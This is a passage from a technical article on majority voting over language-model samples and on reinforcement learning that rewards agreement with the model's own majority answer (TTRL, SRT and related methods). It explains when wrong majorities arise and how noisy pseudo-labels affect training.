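If the mode is correct, B is 0 and the formula reduces to U = V, so the vote fails only when it misses the mode by chance. If the mode is wrong, the formula becomes U = 1 − V, and the vote can succeed only by missing the mode. With eleven votes, V is about 25% at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. The vote is therefore wrong about 25% of the time at p = 0.6, where the mode is correct, and about 75% of the time at p = 0.4, where it is wrong.

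V shrinks quickly as the number of samples m grows. Wang, Wang and colleagues bound it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value:

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²)

The bound is loose. For 101 votes at p = 0.6, it guarantees only that V is below 13%, when the true value is about 2%. It is more useful for showing how the required number of samples grows as p approaches one half. Halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number. To guarantee that V is at most 5%, the formula requires 150 samples at p = 0.6, about 600 at p = 0.55 and about 15,000 at p = 0.51.

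The same inequality extends to questions with many answers. If the mode leads a particular rival by a probability margin of Δ, the chance that the rival ties or overtakes it in m samples is at most exp(−mΔ²/2), and adding these bounds over all the rivals gives a bound on V. The vote's reliability therefore depends on the gap between the two leading answers, and the leading answer's share alone can mislead. For example, a leading answer with a 30% share and scattered rivals is safer than one with a 50% share and a single rival at 45%.

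Drawing more samples cannot correct a model's most probable answer if it is wrong, but it can make the majority answer vary less. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on its own majority answers to 83 AMC problems, the accuracy of those answers fluctuated less with 64 samples per question than with 16. The model's votes on these problems ranged from nearly unanimous to badly split, so the number of samples needed for a stable result differs greatly from question to question.

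### Why the votes cannot reveal a wrong mode

If the two leading answers have close vote counts, another batch of samples might reverse their order. The counts therefore show when finite-rollout variation might change the majority answer, but they don't show population-majority bias.

A model might give its most common answer in 29 of 32 samples on each of two questions, and be right on the first and wrong on the second. The counts are identical, so any procedure that uses only the counts must treat both questions the same way, and if it accepts the correct answer, it also accepts the wrong one. Drawing another thousand samples would only estimate the same proportions more precisely. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias toward a wrong answer is generally impossible to identify without outside information, so their training method aims only to limit the damage from the variation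 that comes from sampling a finite number of rollouts.

In one of their training runs, they trained a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own majority answers to the AIME 2025 problems, which it had initially solved in 0.8% of attempts. The average vote share of the majority answer rose towards 100% during training, but the fraction of majority answers that were correct stayed close to zero, so agreement alone would have given a false impression of success.

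This does not contradict the finding that high vote shares correlated with high accuracy on GSM8K. Researchers can measure this correlation on questions with gold labels and then use it to estimate how reliable a 90% vote share is on similar questions. The estimate depends on the gold labels as well as the votes. It is also only an average for all questions with that share, so it doesn't identify which near-unanimous answers are wrong, and it may not hold for harder questions or for a model whose distribution has changed through training.

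Changing the temperature does not remove this limit. When two temperatures produce two different winners, the counts do not show which winner to believe.

### How often the majority is wrong

The false-majority rate is the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite rates of 25.85% for MATH-500 and 73.33% for AIME 2024. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured these rates in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* to show why a vote may need an outside check.

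Liao and colleagues do not name the model when they report this measurement. It is probably Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model. They use it by default, with 64 samples per question, when they test the components of their method. That model's pass@1 was 32.7% on MATH-500 and 7.7% on the harder AIME 2024. If it is the model they measured, its majority answers were right far more often, on about 74% and 27% of the questions.

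The AIME rate corresponds to 22 of the 30 problems, so a change of two problems would shift it by almost seven percentage points. The MATH-500 rate corresponds to 129.25 of 500 problems, which suggests it is an average over several batches of samples.

Both rates depend on the model as well as the benchmark. A false-majority rate is 100% minus the vote's accuracy, and it is much lower for stronger models. Fu and colleagues reported the accuracy of majority votes over 512 samples for open reasoning models, which implies false-majority rates of 3% to 20% on AIME 2025 and 7% to 37% on HMMT 2025. Ma and Zhang found a rate of 21.6% for the three models they tested on recent competition questions. As models improve, researchers move on to harder questions, where wrong majorities are common again.

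A strong model's accuracy can vary widely between questions on the same exam. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 780 times on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The model did well on many but was only occasionally correct on problems 10 and 12. With that many samples, bad luck cannot explain the low accuracy on these two problems. Whether a vote would still get them right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

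Wu, Tan and colleagues likewise report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often a minority of the samples on complex reasoning tasks. A correct answer can still win the vote without a majority, as the 30% example shows, but it loses if any single wrong answer is more common.

Measured false-majority rates also include marking errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang, which found that 16.4% of the answers a checker had marked wrong were correct. Some reference answers were incomplete, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Another study in the survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500. If a checker rejects the form in which a model usually writes a correct answer, it counts a correct majority as a false one. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower than the published ones, with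 a larger difference for answers such as algebraic expressions than for the integers used in the AIME.

### Errors that many samples share

Whether the majority is right depends largely on what kind of mistake the model makes. For example, a cyclist rides up a hill at 10 km/h and back down the same road at 30 km/h. The average speed for the whole trip is 15 km/h, because the climb takes three times as long as the descent, but averaging the two speeds gives 20. An arithmetic slip could produce almost any number, whereas this method always produces 20, so a model that often uses it will repeat the same wrong answer.

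The correct answer can win the vote even when most responses are wrong. Suppose a problem requires 40 steps and the model performs each step correctly 95% of the time. The probability that a response contains no slips is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of responses are wrong. Slips at different steps lead to different wrong answers, and even if every slip at a given step led to the same wrong answer, that answer would appear in at most 5% of responses. The correct answer is therefore still the most frequent.

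Now suppose the problem's wording is ambiguous and the model adopts the wrong reading 60% of the time before carrying out the same 40 steps. The correct answer's probability falls to 40% of 13%, or about 5%. Correct calculation from the wrong reading also leads to a single answer, which has a probability of 60% of 13%, or about 8%, so the wrong answer wins the vote. These numbers are invented, but they show why an error at the start of a solution is more dangerous to a vote than the same number of errors spread over its steps. Calculating more accurately would not help, because it would raise the probability of both answers in the same proportion.

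The same pattern appears in multiple-choice tests, where students who get a question wrong often choose the same wrong option. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), an educational dataset, includes a task in which a language model predicts the most popular wrong option. The instructions list possible reasons for its popularity, including a common misconception, a partial understanding of the concept and a predictable calculation slip. A test designer would expect these reasons to apply to people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they plausibly pick up some of the same misconceptions, but their shared errors need not match those of students.

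Trick questions are written so that a method that usually works gives the wrong answer. In the biscuit example, scaling the sugar by 8/12 gives the right amount. But if a tray of 12 biscuits takes 15 minutes to bake, the same scaling gives 10 minutes for a tray of 8, which still needs about 15. A model trained on many scaling problems might scale the baking time in most of its samples.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tested this kind of error on benchmark problems altered in ways that either preserved or broke the original solution strategy. On the strategy-breaking versions, majority-vote accuracy was 11.5 points lower than on the original problems for GSM8K and 13.7 points lower for MATH-500. Accuracy on the strategy-preserving versions was higher than on the originals, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop.

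The evidence that the old strategy itself caused the wrong majorities is weaker. The trap created by the alteration accounted for 18.5% of the wrong majority answers on GSM8K and only 5.6% on MATH-500, so most had some other cause. The paper applies its explanation only to GSM8K. The altered problems may also have been harder in ways that led to new mistakes.

Writing out the reasoning does not necessarily prevent a model from repeating the same error across samples. Li and colleagues found that asking for a chain of thought widened the gap between the two most common answers. The wider gap helps when the leading answer is correct, but if the model starts by misreading the problem, consistent reasoning also concentrates the votes on a wrong answer.

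Showing a model its own sampled solutions and asking it to solve the problem again does not reliably overcome a common error either, at least on problems the model already finds difficult. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one correct solution to a hard AIME problem together with up to 12 incorrect ones, in random order. Accuracy fell as the number of incorrect solutions increased.

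### The surprisingly popular answer

If a misconception is common enough, choosing the most popular answer means choosing the misconception. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, proposed a rule for human crowds that can overturn such a majority. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, whether or not it has the most votes:

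choose the answer with the largest (actual share − average predicted share)

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know about Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, because they can see that the mistake is easy to make. The share of people who say yes is therefore lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

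A numerical example shows why the rule can work. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. Nobody is certain which is the case, so each person predicts a share of yes answers between 60% and 90%. Those who answer yes might predict 85% on average, and those who answer no might predict 73%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, and the average prediction is about 80%. "Yes" wins the vote, but its share is about 20 points lower than predicted, which makes the share for "no" about 20 points higher than predicted.

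If Philadelphia really were the capital, 90% would say yes. That is higher than any prediction between the two figures, so the rule would correctly select "yes". The rule can select a popular answer because it compares the actual vote with what people expected when they did not know which of the two situations they were in.

The argument assumes that people have a reasonable idea of how the vote would turn out in each situation, and that an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false. If those who know the correct answer wrongly assume that everyone else knows it too, that answer may not get more votes than predicted. In experiments on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

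The rule is consistent with the conclusion that votes alone cannot reveal when the most frequent answer is wrong, because it also uses the predictions. Ordinary self-consistency doesn't collect predictions, but one could ask a model, after each sampled answer, what share of its other samples will agree. However, the samples come from the same weights, so they draw on the same learned knowledge and differ only in what each chain of thought happens to bring up. If the model predicted its own vote shares perfectly, every answer would be exactly as popular as expected, and the rule could not select one.

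Another possibility is to ask the model how most people would answer. A model that usually says Harrisburg could still predict that many people will say Philadelphia. This would give a comparison from outside the vote, but the reasoning behind the original rule would not apply directly, because the model would be predicting the answers of people who are not the voters. It would also be hard to use on a new mathematics problem, which may have no common human answer to predict. The 2017 experiments used human respondents, so they do not show whether either version would beat a plain majority vote over a model's samples.

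## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority

Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model on its own majority answers, so that it would not have to generate dozens of responses to every question. Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with PaLM in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022).

"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" sampled 32 responses from PaLM to each training question and used the majority answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as the correct answer. It then trained PaLM on the responses that reached this answer and discarded the rest. Each question therefore supplied as many training responses as its majority answer had votes, which could be 30 for one question and 8 for another. On GSM8K, wrong majority answers tended to have fewer votes, so wrong pseudo-labels made up a smaller share of the training text than of the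 questions.

| Test | Single response before → after (%) | Vote before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with numbers) | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 85.2 → 88.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (does one text follow from another?) | 58.9 → 65.3 | 64.5 → 66.5 |
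| ANLI-A3 (the same task, other items) | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 |

On GSM8K, a single response from the fine-tuned model was nearly as accurate as the original model's majority vote over 32 responses, and a vote over five of the fine-tuned model's responses was more accurate. Most of the gain in single-response accuracy depended on the reasoning in the training text. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the majority answers, without the reasoning, single-response accuracy rose to 61.6% instead of 73.5%.

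The model also improved on tests whose questions it had not trained on. After training on all six datasets, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.8% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 75.3% to 77.8% on StrategyQA. PaLM also wrote new questions, given only ten real GSM8K questions as examples, and training on its majority answers to them raised its GSM8K accuracy to 66.2%.

Training raised PaLM's best temperature for voting from 0.7 to 1.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its responses becoming less varied.

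### Preferring common answers to rare ones

Fine-tuning on the majority's responses discards the other responses. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses some of them. For each question, the method samples eight responses and pairs one that gives the most common answer with one that gives the least common. It then trains the model to prefer the response with the more common answer, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

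With y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the model in training and π₀ for the model before the current round, the main part of the loss is

−w log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Minimising the loss raises the probability of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻. An additional term directly raises the probability of y⁺. The weight w is the difference between the two answers' votes divided by the number of samples. In the biscuit example, 1/2 has four votes out of ten and 5/12 has one, so w would be 0.3. A pair from a nearly unanimous vote counts for about three times as much.

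The biscuit question would not have made it into the first round of training on mathematics, though, because Prasad and colleagues dropped questions on which the leading answer had less than half of the votes. They tested several thresholds on MATH:

| Minimum vote share | Training pairs | Accuracy of preferred minus rejected response (points) | Test accuracy after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
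| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.8 |

A stricter threshold gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them, and at 70% there were too few. It also removes the questions that are hard for the model, which it most needs to learn from.

After two rounds, Llama-3 8B's accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. The same kind of training with gold labels reached 64.3% and 20.3%. Fine-tuning on majority responses alone, as Huang and colleagues had done, reached 56.7% and 17.0% with this model. Most of the improvement came in the first round. In the second round, the model's eight-sample vote became slightly less accurate on both tests, and a third round added little.

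Prasad and colleagues also trained on test questions. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles whose solutions are not public, so the researchers built their pairs from the test puzzles and from variations that the model wrote. The share of puzzles solved rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% of a Llama-3 model almost nine times as large. Nearly all of the gain was on the easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on the hard ones rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

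### Why the first vote looked like a ceiling

Suppose a model's majority answers are right on 66 of 100 questions, and training on them succeeds completely, so the model always gives its old majority answer. A single response is then right on those 66 questions and wrong on the other 34. On this reasoning, the starting model's maj@n is the highest pass@1 that training on its votes can produce. Zuo and colleagues describe it as the upper limit of traditional self-training.

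The limit is strict only for the questions that supplied the pseudo-labels, and only if those labels never change. Huang and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on another, and on three of their six tests a single response from the trained model beat the old vote. Prasad and colleagues found the same on GSM8K, where the trained model scored 63.9% and the starting model scored 51.8% with eight votes. Practice on some questions can evidently improve the answers to others. But both methods used each set of votes for a whole round of training, so the pseudo-labels could not benefit from any improvement until the round was over.

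### Voting again after every update

In the spring of 2025, two groups independently removed that delay by making the vote part of the reinforcement learning loop. Zuo and colleagues published test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in April. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed in May with self-rewarded training (SRT). The algorithm is the same in both:

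1. Take a batch of questions without answers, and draw n responses to each from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers a₁, …, aₙ and make the most frequent one, â, the pseudo-label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not: rᵢ = 1(aᵢ = â).
4. Turn the rewards into advantages and update the model's weights, exactly as with gold labels.
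5. Throw the pseudo-labels away and return to step 1 with the updated model, which votes afresh.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary training with verifiable rewards, which uses the gold label instead of the vote. A training group usually contains 16 to 64 responses anyway, so the vote requires no extra computation, as Shafayat and colleagues note. Any algorithm that accepts a reward for each response can use the vote. Zuo and colleagues tried GRPO and two other algorithms on MATH-500 and found almost the same learning curve with all three.

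Every response now contributes to training. Those that agree with the majority become more likely and those that disagree become less likely.

A simplified example shows how this affects later votes. Suppose the model picks directly among the four answers to the biscuit question, with probabilities of 40% for 1/2, 30% for 9/8, 20% for 2/3 and 10% for 5/12. One large update towards 1/2 might raise its probability to 48% and lower that of 9/8 to 25%. Its lead would then grow from 10 points to 23, making it more likely to win the next vote. But if 9/8 had won the first vote by chance, an update of the same size would have left 9/8 at 37% and 1/2 at 35%, making the wrong answer the population mode. Real updates are much smaller, so it would take a run of unlucky votes to reverse the order.

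The example also shows that voting on a single question reinforces whichever answer is ahead. If 9/8 had been the most common answer from the start, repeated votes on the biscuit question alone would normally have strengthened it. A wrong majority generally becomes right only through training on other questions, which changes the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make this argument in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* and conclude that no account that treats each question separately can explain TTRL's results.

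### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues used the reward for test-time training, which means updating a model on the unlabelled questions it is about to answer. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of the model on the questions and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The training never used the gold labels, but the scores are not comparable with those of a model that was not trained on the questions.

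For each question, they drew 64 responses for the vote but used only 32 for the update, because more samples improve the estimate of the majority but computing the update from all of them would take a lot of computation. Smaller benchmarks needed more repetition, so training ran for 10 episodes, or passes through the questions, on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024. The AIME run therefore drew more than 5,000 responses to each of its 30 problems.

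The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
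| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In the best-known result, the average number of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved rose from about 4 to 12 out of 30. Similar gains appeared when Zuo and colleagues later repeated the training three times with an early version of their code. The resulting models solved 13, 13 and 14 problems with greedy decoding.

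With so few problems, the result also depends on how accuracy is measured. Training doubled the smallest model's average score on AIME when responses were sampled. With greedy decoding, which produces the single answer a user would get at zero temperature, the model solved 6 of the 30 problems both before and after training. That comparison relies on a starting score that Zuo and colleagues took from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The same model's gain on MATH-500 was large by either measure, and the 7B model improved on AIME under greedy decoding as well.

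On GPQA, the vote contributed little when a model was close to guessing. The two mathematics models started at 25% and 29%, where guessing would give 25%, and neither changed by more than 1.4 points, or about three questions. Models that started with more knowledge of the subject gained more, up to 4.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

Gains were smaller outside the Qwen family. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 15 points, compared with 20 for the similarly sized Qwen2.5 model that is not specialised in mathematics, and two Mistral models gained 10 and 5 points. On AIME, one Mistral model rose from 1.3% to 3.3% and the other fell from 0.8% to zero. A majority vote is unlikely to select the correct answer when a model almost never produces it.

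Models already trained extensively on reasoning still improved. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. It gained only 1.3 points on MATH-500, where it started at 89.6%. Two other models, including Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on, gained about 10 points.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each mathematics benchmark in turn and tested it on the others, and accuracy rose substantially in every case. Memorising the majority answers to one benchmark should not improve accuracy on another, so the model had learned something that carries over. That could be as simple as finishing within the limit of 3,072 tokens, since its responses also became much shorter.

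### Beating the starting model's vote

TTRL exceeded the supposed ceiling, even though the ceiling ought to apply more directly to TTRL than to the earlier methods, because TTRL trains and tests on the same questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, its average single-response accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its majority vote over 16 samples before training. They also compared 64 responses per question from the 7B model before and after training, and on every benchmark the trained model's average single-response accuracy was higher than the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote.

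On MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues report that the starting model's majority vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the questions. After training, single responses scored 83.4%, 17 points above the old vote, and the new vote scored 85.2%, so voting added less than two points. Training that only taught the model to give its original majority answer in a single response would have stopped at 66.4%.

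Zuo and colleagues attribute the result to the online loop, in which a better model produces better pseudo-labels, which improve the model further. In their AMC run, single-response accuracy and majority accuracy did rise together. They also note that a wrong pseudo-label can still give most responses the correct reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

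Shafayat and colleagues got a more modest result from the same starting model. They too trained on test questions, and compared the vote over 32 samples before and after training. They describe the gains as noticeable but relatively limited, and larger on the larger test sets. The two groups used different sampling settings, length limits and learning rates, any of which could change how good the initial vote looks. The trained model's gain over the old vote therefore depends a good deal on the set-up, and 17 points is probably at the high end.

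By the end of Shafayat and colleagues' test-time training, for almost every question, the model gave the same answer each time they sampled it. When all the samples for a question agree, they receive equal rewards, so learning stops and wrong answers stay wrong.

TTRL can also be compared with training on the test questions with their true answers. The score from that training isn't a fair test result, but it shows how much the wrong pseudo-labels lower accuracy. Zuo and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and found that TTRL's accuracy curve came close to the curve for the true answers. About two thirds of the pseudo-labels on this benchmark were right from the beginning, so the two runs received identical rewards on most questions. The comparison doesn't show that wrong labels are equally harmless on a test like AIME, where most of the initial majorities were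 wrong.

Zuo and colleagues also compare their 7B model with models trained by reinforcement learning on labelled data. With greedy decoding, it averaged 65.0% accuracy across AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The best of the others, which had trained on 8,900 labelled problems, averaged 62.0%. But only their model had trained on the test questions, and they acknowledge that the comparison seems unfair.

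### Training on large question sets

SRT gives a fairer comparison, because Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the 17,398 problems of the DAPO set. They trained on each set twice, once with gold labels and once with the majority-vote reward, and measured average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

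Each update used 16 questions with 32 responses to each question, and all 32 were used for both voting and training. Responses without a readable final answer were not counted in the vote, and a question was left out of the update if none of its responses had a readable answer. The training algorithm was RLOO, which works much like GRPO because it compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

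On the MATH and AIME training sets, the best score with the majority-vote reward essentially matched the best score with gold labels. On DAPO, the two runs improved at a similar rate at first, but the majority-vote run peaked at about 75% of the score that gold labels eventually reached. On all three sets, the majority-vote run's peak was about double the starting model's score.

The 75% figure slightly overstates the method's benefit because it includes what the model could do before training. If the majority-vote run doubled the starting score and reached 75% of the gold-label score, then gold labels multiplied the starting score by about 2.7. The majority-vote reward therefore produced roughly 60% of the improvement that gold labels did.

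The DAPO peak came after 400 to 600 updates, when the model had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. Accuracy then fell, while the run with gold labels kept improving. Matching the gold-label peak on the other sets also required knowing when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labelled validation set to decide this, so training without any labels would need some other signal for when to stop.

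Their results also cast doubt on how much the repeated voting contributes. In one experiment, they took a single vote per question from the model before training and used the winning answers as fixed pseudo-labels for the whole run. The model still sampled new responses at every step, but its pseudo-labels did not improve. Performance was comparable to that of SRT, and training was more stable. On held-out problems, most of the benefit seems to come from reinforcement learning on reasonably accurate labels, whether or not the labels improve during training.

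Wilson and colleagues later compared gold labels with majority-vote rewards on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained two copies from the same weights, changing only the reward. At each step, both copies saw the same batch of 256 questions and gave 16 responses to each. The copy trained with gold labels finished with higher majority accuracy on problems outside the training set. The majority-vote reward mainly produced sharpening: it moved probability towards answers the model already preferred, which raised the accuracy of single responses. A comparison based on pass@1 alone, like the one in SRT, can therefore understate what gold labels add.

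### The models and tasks covered so far

Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that it works better on larger models. The table supports this only weakly. The final scores of the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 differ by less than 3 points on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 and by 4 points on GPQA. The 7B model specialised in mathematics beats the 32B general model by wide margins on AIME and AMC, which suggests that prior training in the subject matters more than size.

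Shafayat and colleagues used one 7B model, and Wilson and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, on fixed pseudo-labels. They showed that a very large model can learn from its own majority answers, but did not test how it would respond to hundreds of rounds of voting and updating.

The size of the question set may matter as much as the size of the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that rewards a model derives from its own outputs have limits as training scales up but remain valuable for test-time training on small datasets. This fits the results for TTRL, which improved steadily on 30 problems, and SRT, which peaked early on 17,398.

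Later methods have reused the reward with other sources of questions. *SeRL* (2025) starts from a small set of problems and has the model write more at each training step. It filters the new problems for quality, diversity and difficulty, and scores the responses by majority vote. *TTVS* (2026), a test-time method, uses TTRL's reward unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined TTRL with DPO, training the model on preference pairs while updating the vote as the model changes.

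Most of this work concerns mathematics because, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out, both the vote and the reward need answers that can be matched exactly. The questions can still involve images if the answers are short. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to models that answer questions about pictures, with a reward based on how often each answer appears and how widely the answers are spread.

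## How wrong majority labels can still give useful training

When Zuo and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, its accuracy tripled even though 63% of the initial majority answers were wrong. This is unexpected because the reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common, which should make the model worse on questions where that answer is wrong. According to He and colleagues, training on small datasets avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong.

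Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority label can still give useful training because many of the individual rewards it produces are correct. Wilson and colleagues instead attribute the effect to how training combines many questions into one update. The evidence favours the second explanation, although it comes mostly from short experiments.

### Lucky hits

Label accuracy is the fraction of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the fraction of responses that receive the same reward the gold label would have given. Reward accuracy can be much higher than label accuracy because a wrong answer correctly scores 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a lucky hit.

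Suppose the pseudo-label for a question is wrong. Let m be the share of responses that agree with it and c the share that are correct.

- Responses that agree with the pseudo-label get 1 but should get 0.
- Correct responses get 0 but should get 1.
- All other responses get 0, as they should.

The reward is therefore wrong only for the first two groups:

reward accuracy = 1 − m − c

If the pseudo-label is correct, every reward is correct and reward accuracy is 100%.

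For example, suppose a model answers a hard question ten times. Three responses share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The majority answer is wrong, so label accuracy for this question is zero. But the six responses with different wrong answers correctly receive zero reward. Only the three majority responses and the correct one receive the wrong reward, so reward accuracy is 60%.

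The formula fits Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run, where label accuracy started at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%. Reward accuracy is 100% on the 37% of questions with correct labels, so it must average about 87% on the rest. On those questions, the wrong majority answer and the correct answer together made up only about 13% of responses. This is consistent with the top answer's low average share of 16.6% across all questions.

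*TR-ICRL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning within the model's context, found a similar gap. Its majority labels were right on 16.56% of AIME 2024 questions, but 71.71% of the rewards were right. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20.00% and 73.33%.

During Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, but reward accuracy stayed above 75%. They see this high reward accuracy as a reliable basis for learning. They also conclude that a weak model may receive more accurate rewards than a stronger one, because its mistakes are more frequent and more scattered.

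### Why accurate rewards can still push the wrong way

Training uses advantages rather than raw rewards. In the example with ten responses, the majority-vote reward averages 0.3, while the gold reward would average 0.1.

| Responses | Number | Advantage with majority label | Advantage with gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 3 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Correct answer | 1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
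| Scattered wrong answers | 6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Training with the majority label makes the popular error more likely and makes both the correct answer and the scattered errors less likely. The six lucky hits don't help the correct answer, because it receives the same reward they do.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this situation with a quantity called Youden's index:

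J = P(reward 1 | correct response) − P(reward 1 | wrong response)

In their model of GRPO, training makes correct answers more likely when J is positive and less likely when J is negative. In the example, the correct response gets no reward and three of the nine wrong responses do, so J is 0 − 3/9, or about −0.33. In general, a wrong majority label gives J = −m/(1 − c), which is always negative. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose with training when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

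Reward accuracy doesn't capture this because most responses to a hard question are wrong and should get a reward of zero. Giving every response zero would be right for nine of the ten responses in the example, compared with six for the majority vote, but the model would learn nothing because all the advantages would be zero. On AIME 2024, where the model's initial pass@1 was 12.9%, giving every response zero would have been about 87% accurate, only about 5 points below the 92% that Zuo and colleagues measured.

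Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, can strengthen the push towards a wrong answer. If a fraction f of the responses match the pseudo-label, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is +1.5 for the popular error in the example and +2.2 for an answer with a 16.6% share. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore argues that when the consensus is weak, a few wrongly rewarded responses can have a disproportionate influence on the update. But because there are fewer of these responses, the total push towards the answer is still smaller than for an answer with half of the votes.

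### Training with only wrong labels

If lucky hits were enough to explain the improvement, a model should learn even when every label is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started from an existing dataset of the model's own wrong answers and used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove those that were actually correct. This left 12,769 problems, each labeled with a wrong answer.

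After training on these labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than after training on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so the lucky hits added nothing measurable beyond teaching the answer format. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but fell behind by up to 6.1 points when each had several.

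The model also received 149% more reward during training with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. The wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make, so it could easily learn to repeat them.

Zhu and Kang also tried random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. A response would rarely match one of these, so nearly every wrong answer should have correctly received a reward of zero. The model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, even though they stopped training early.

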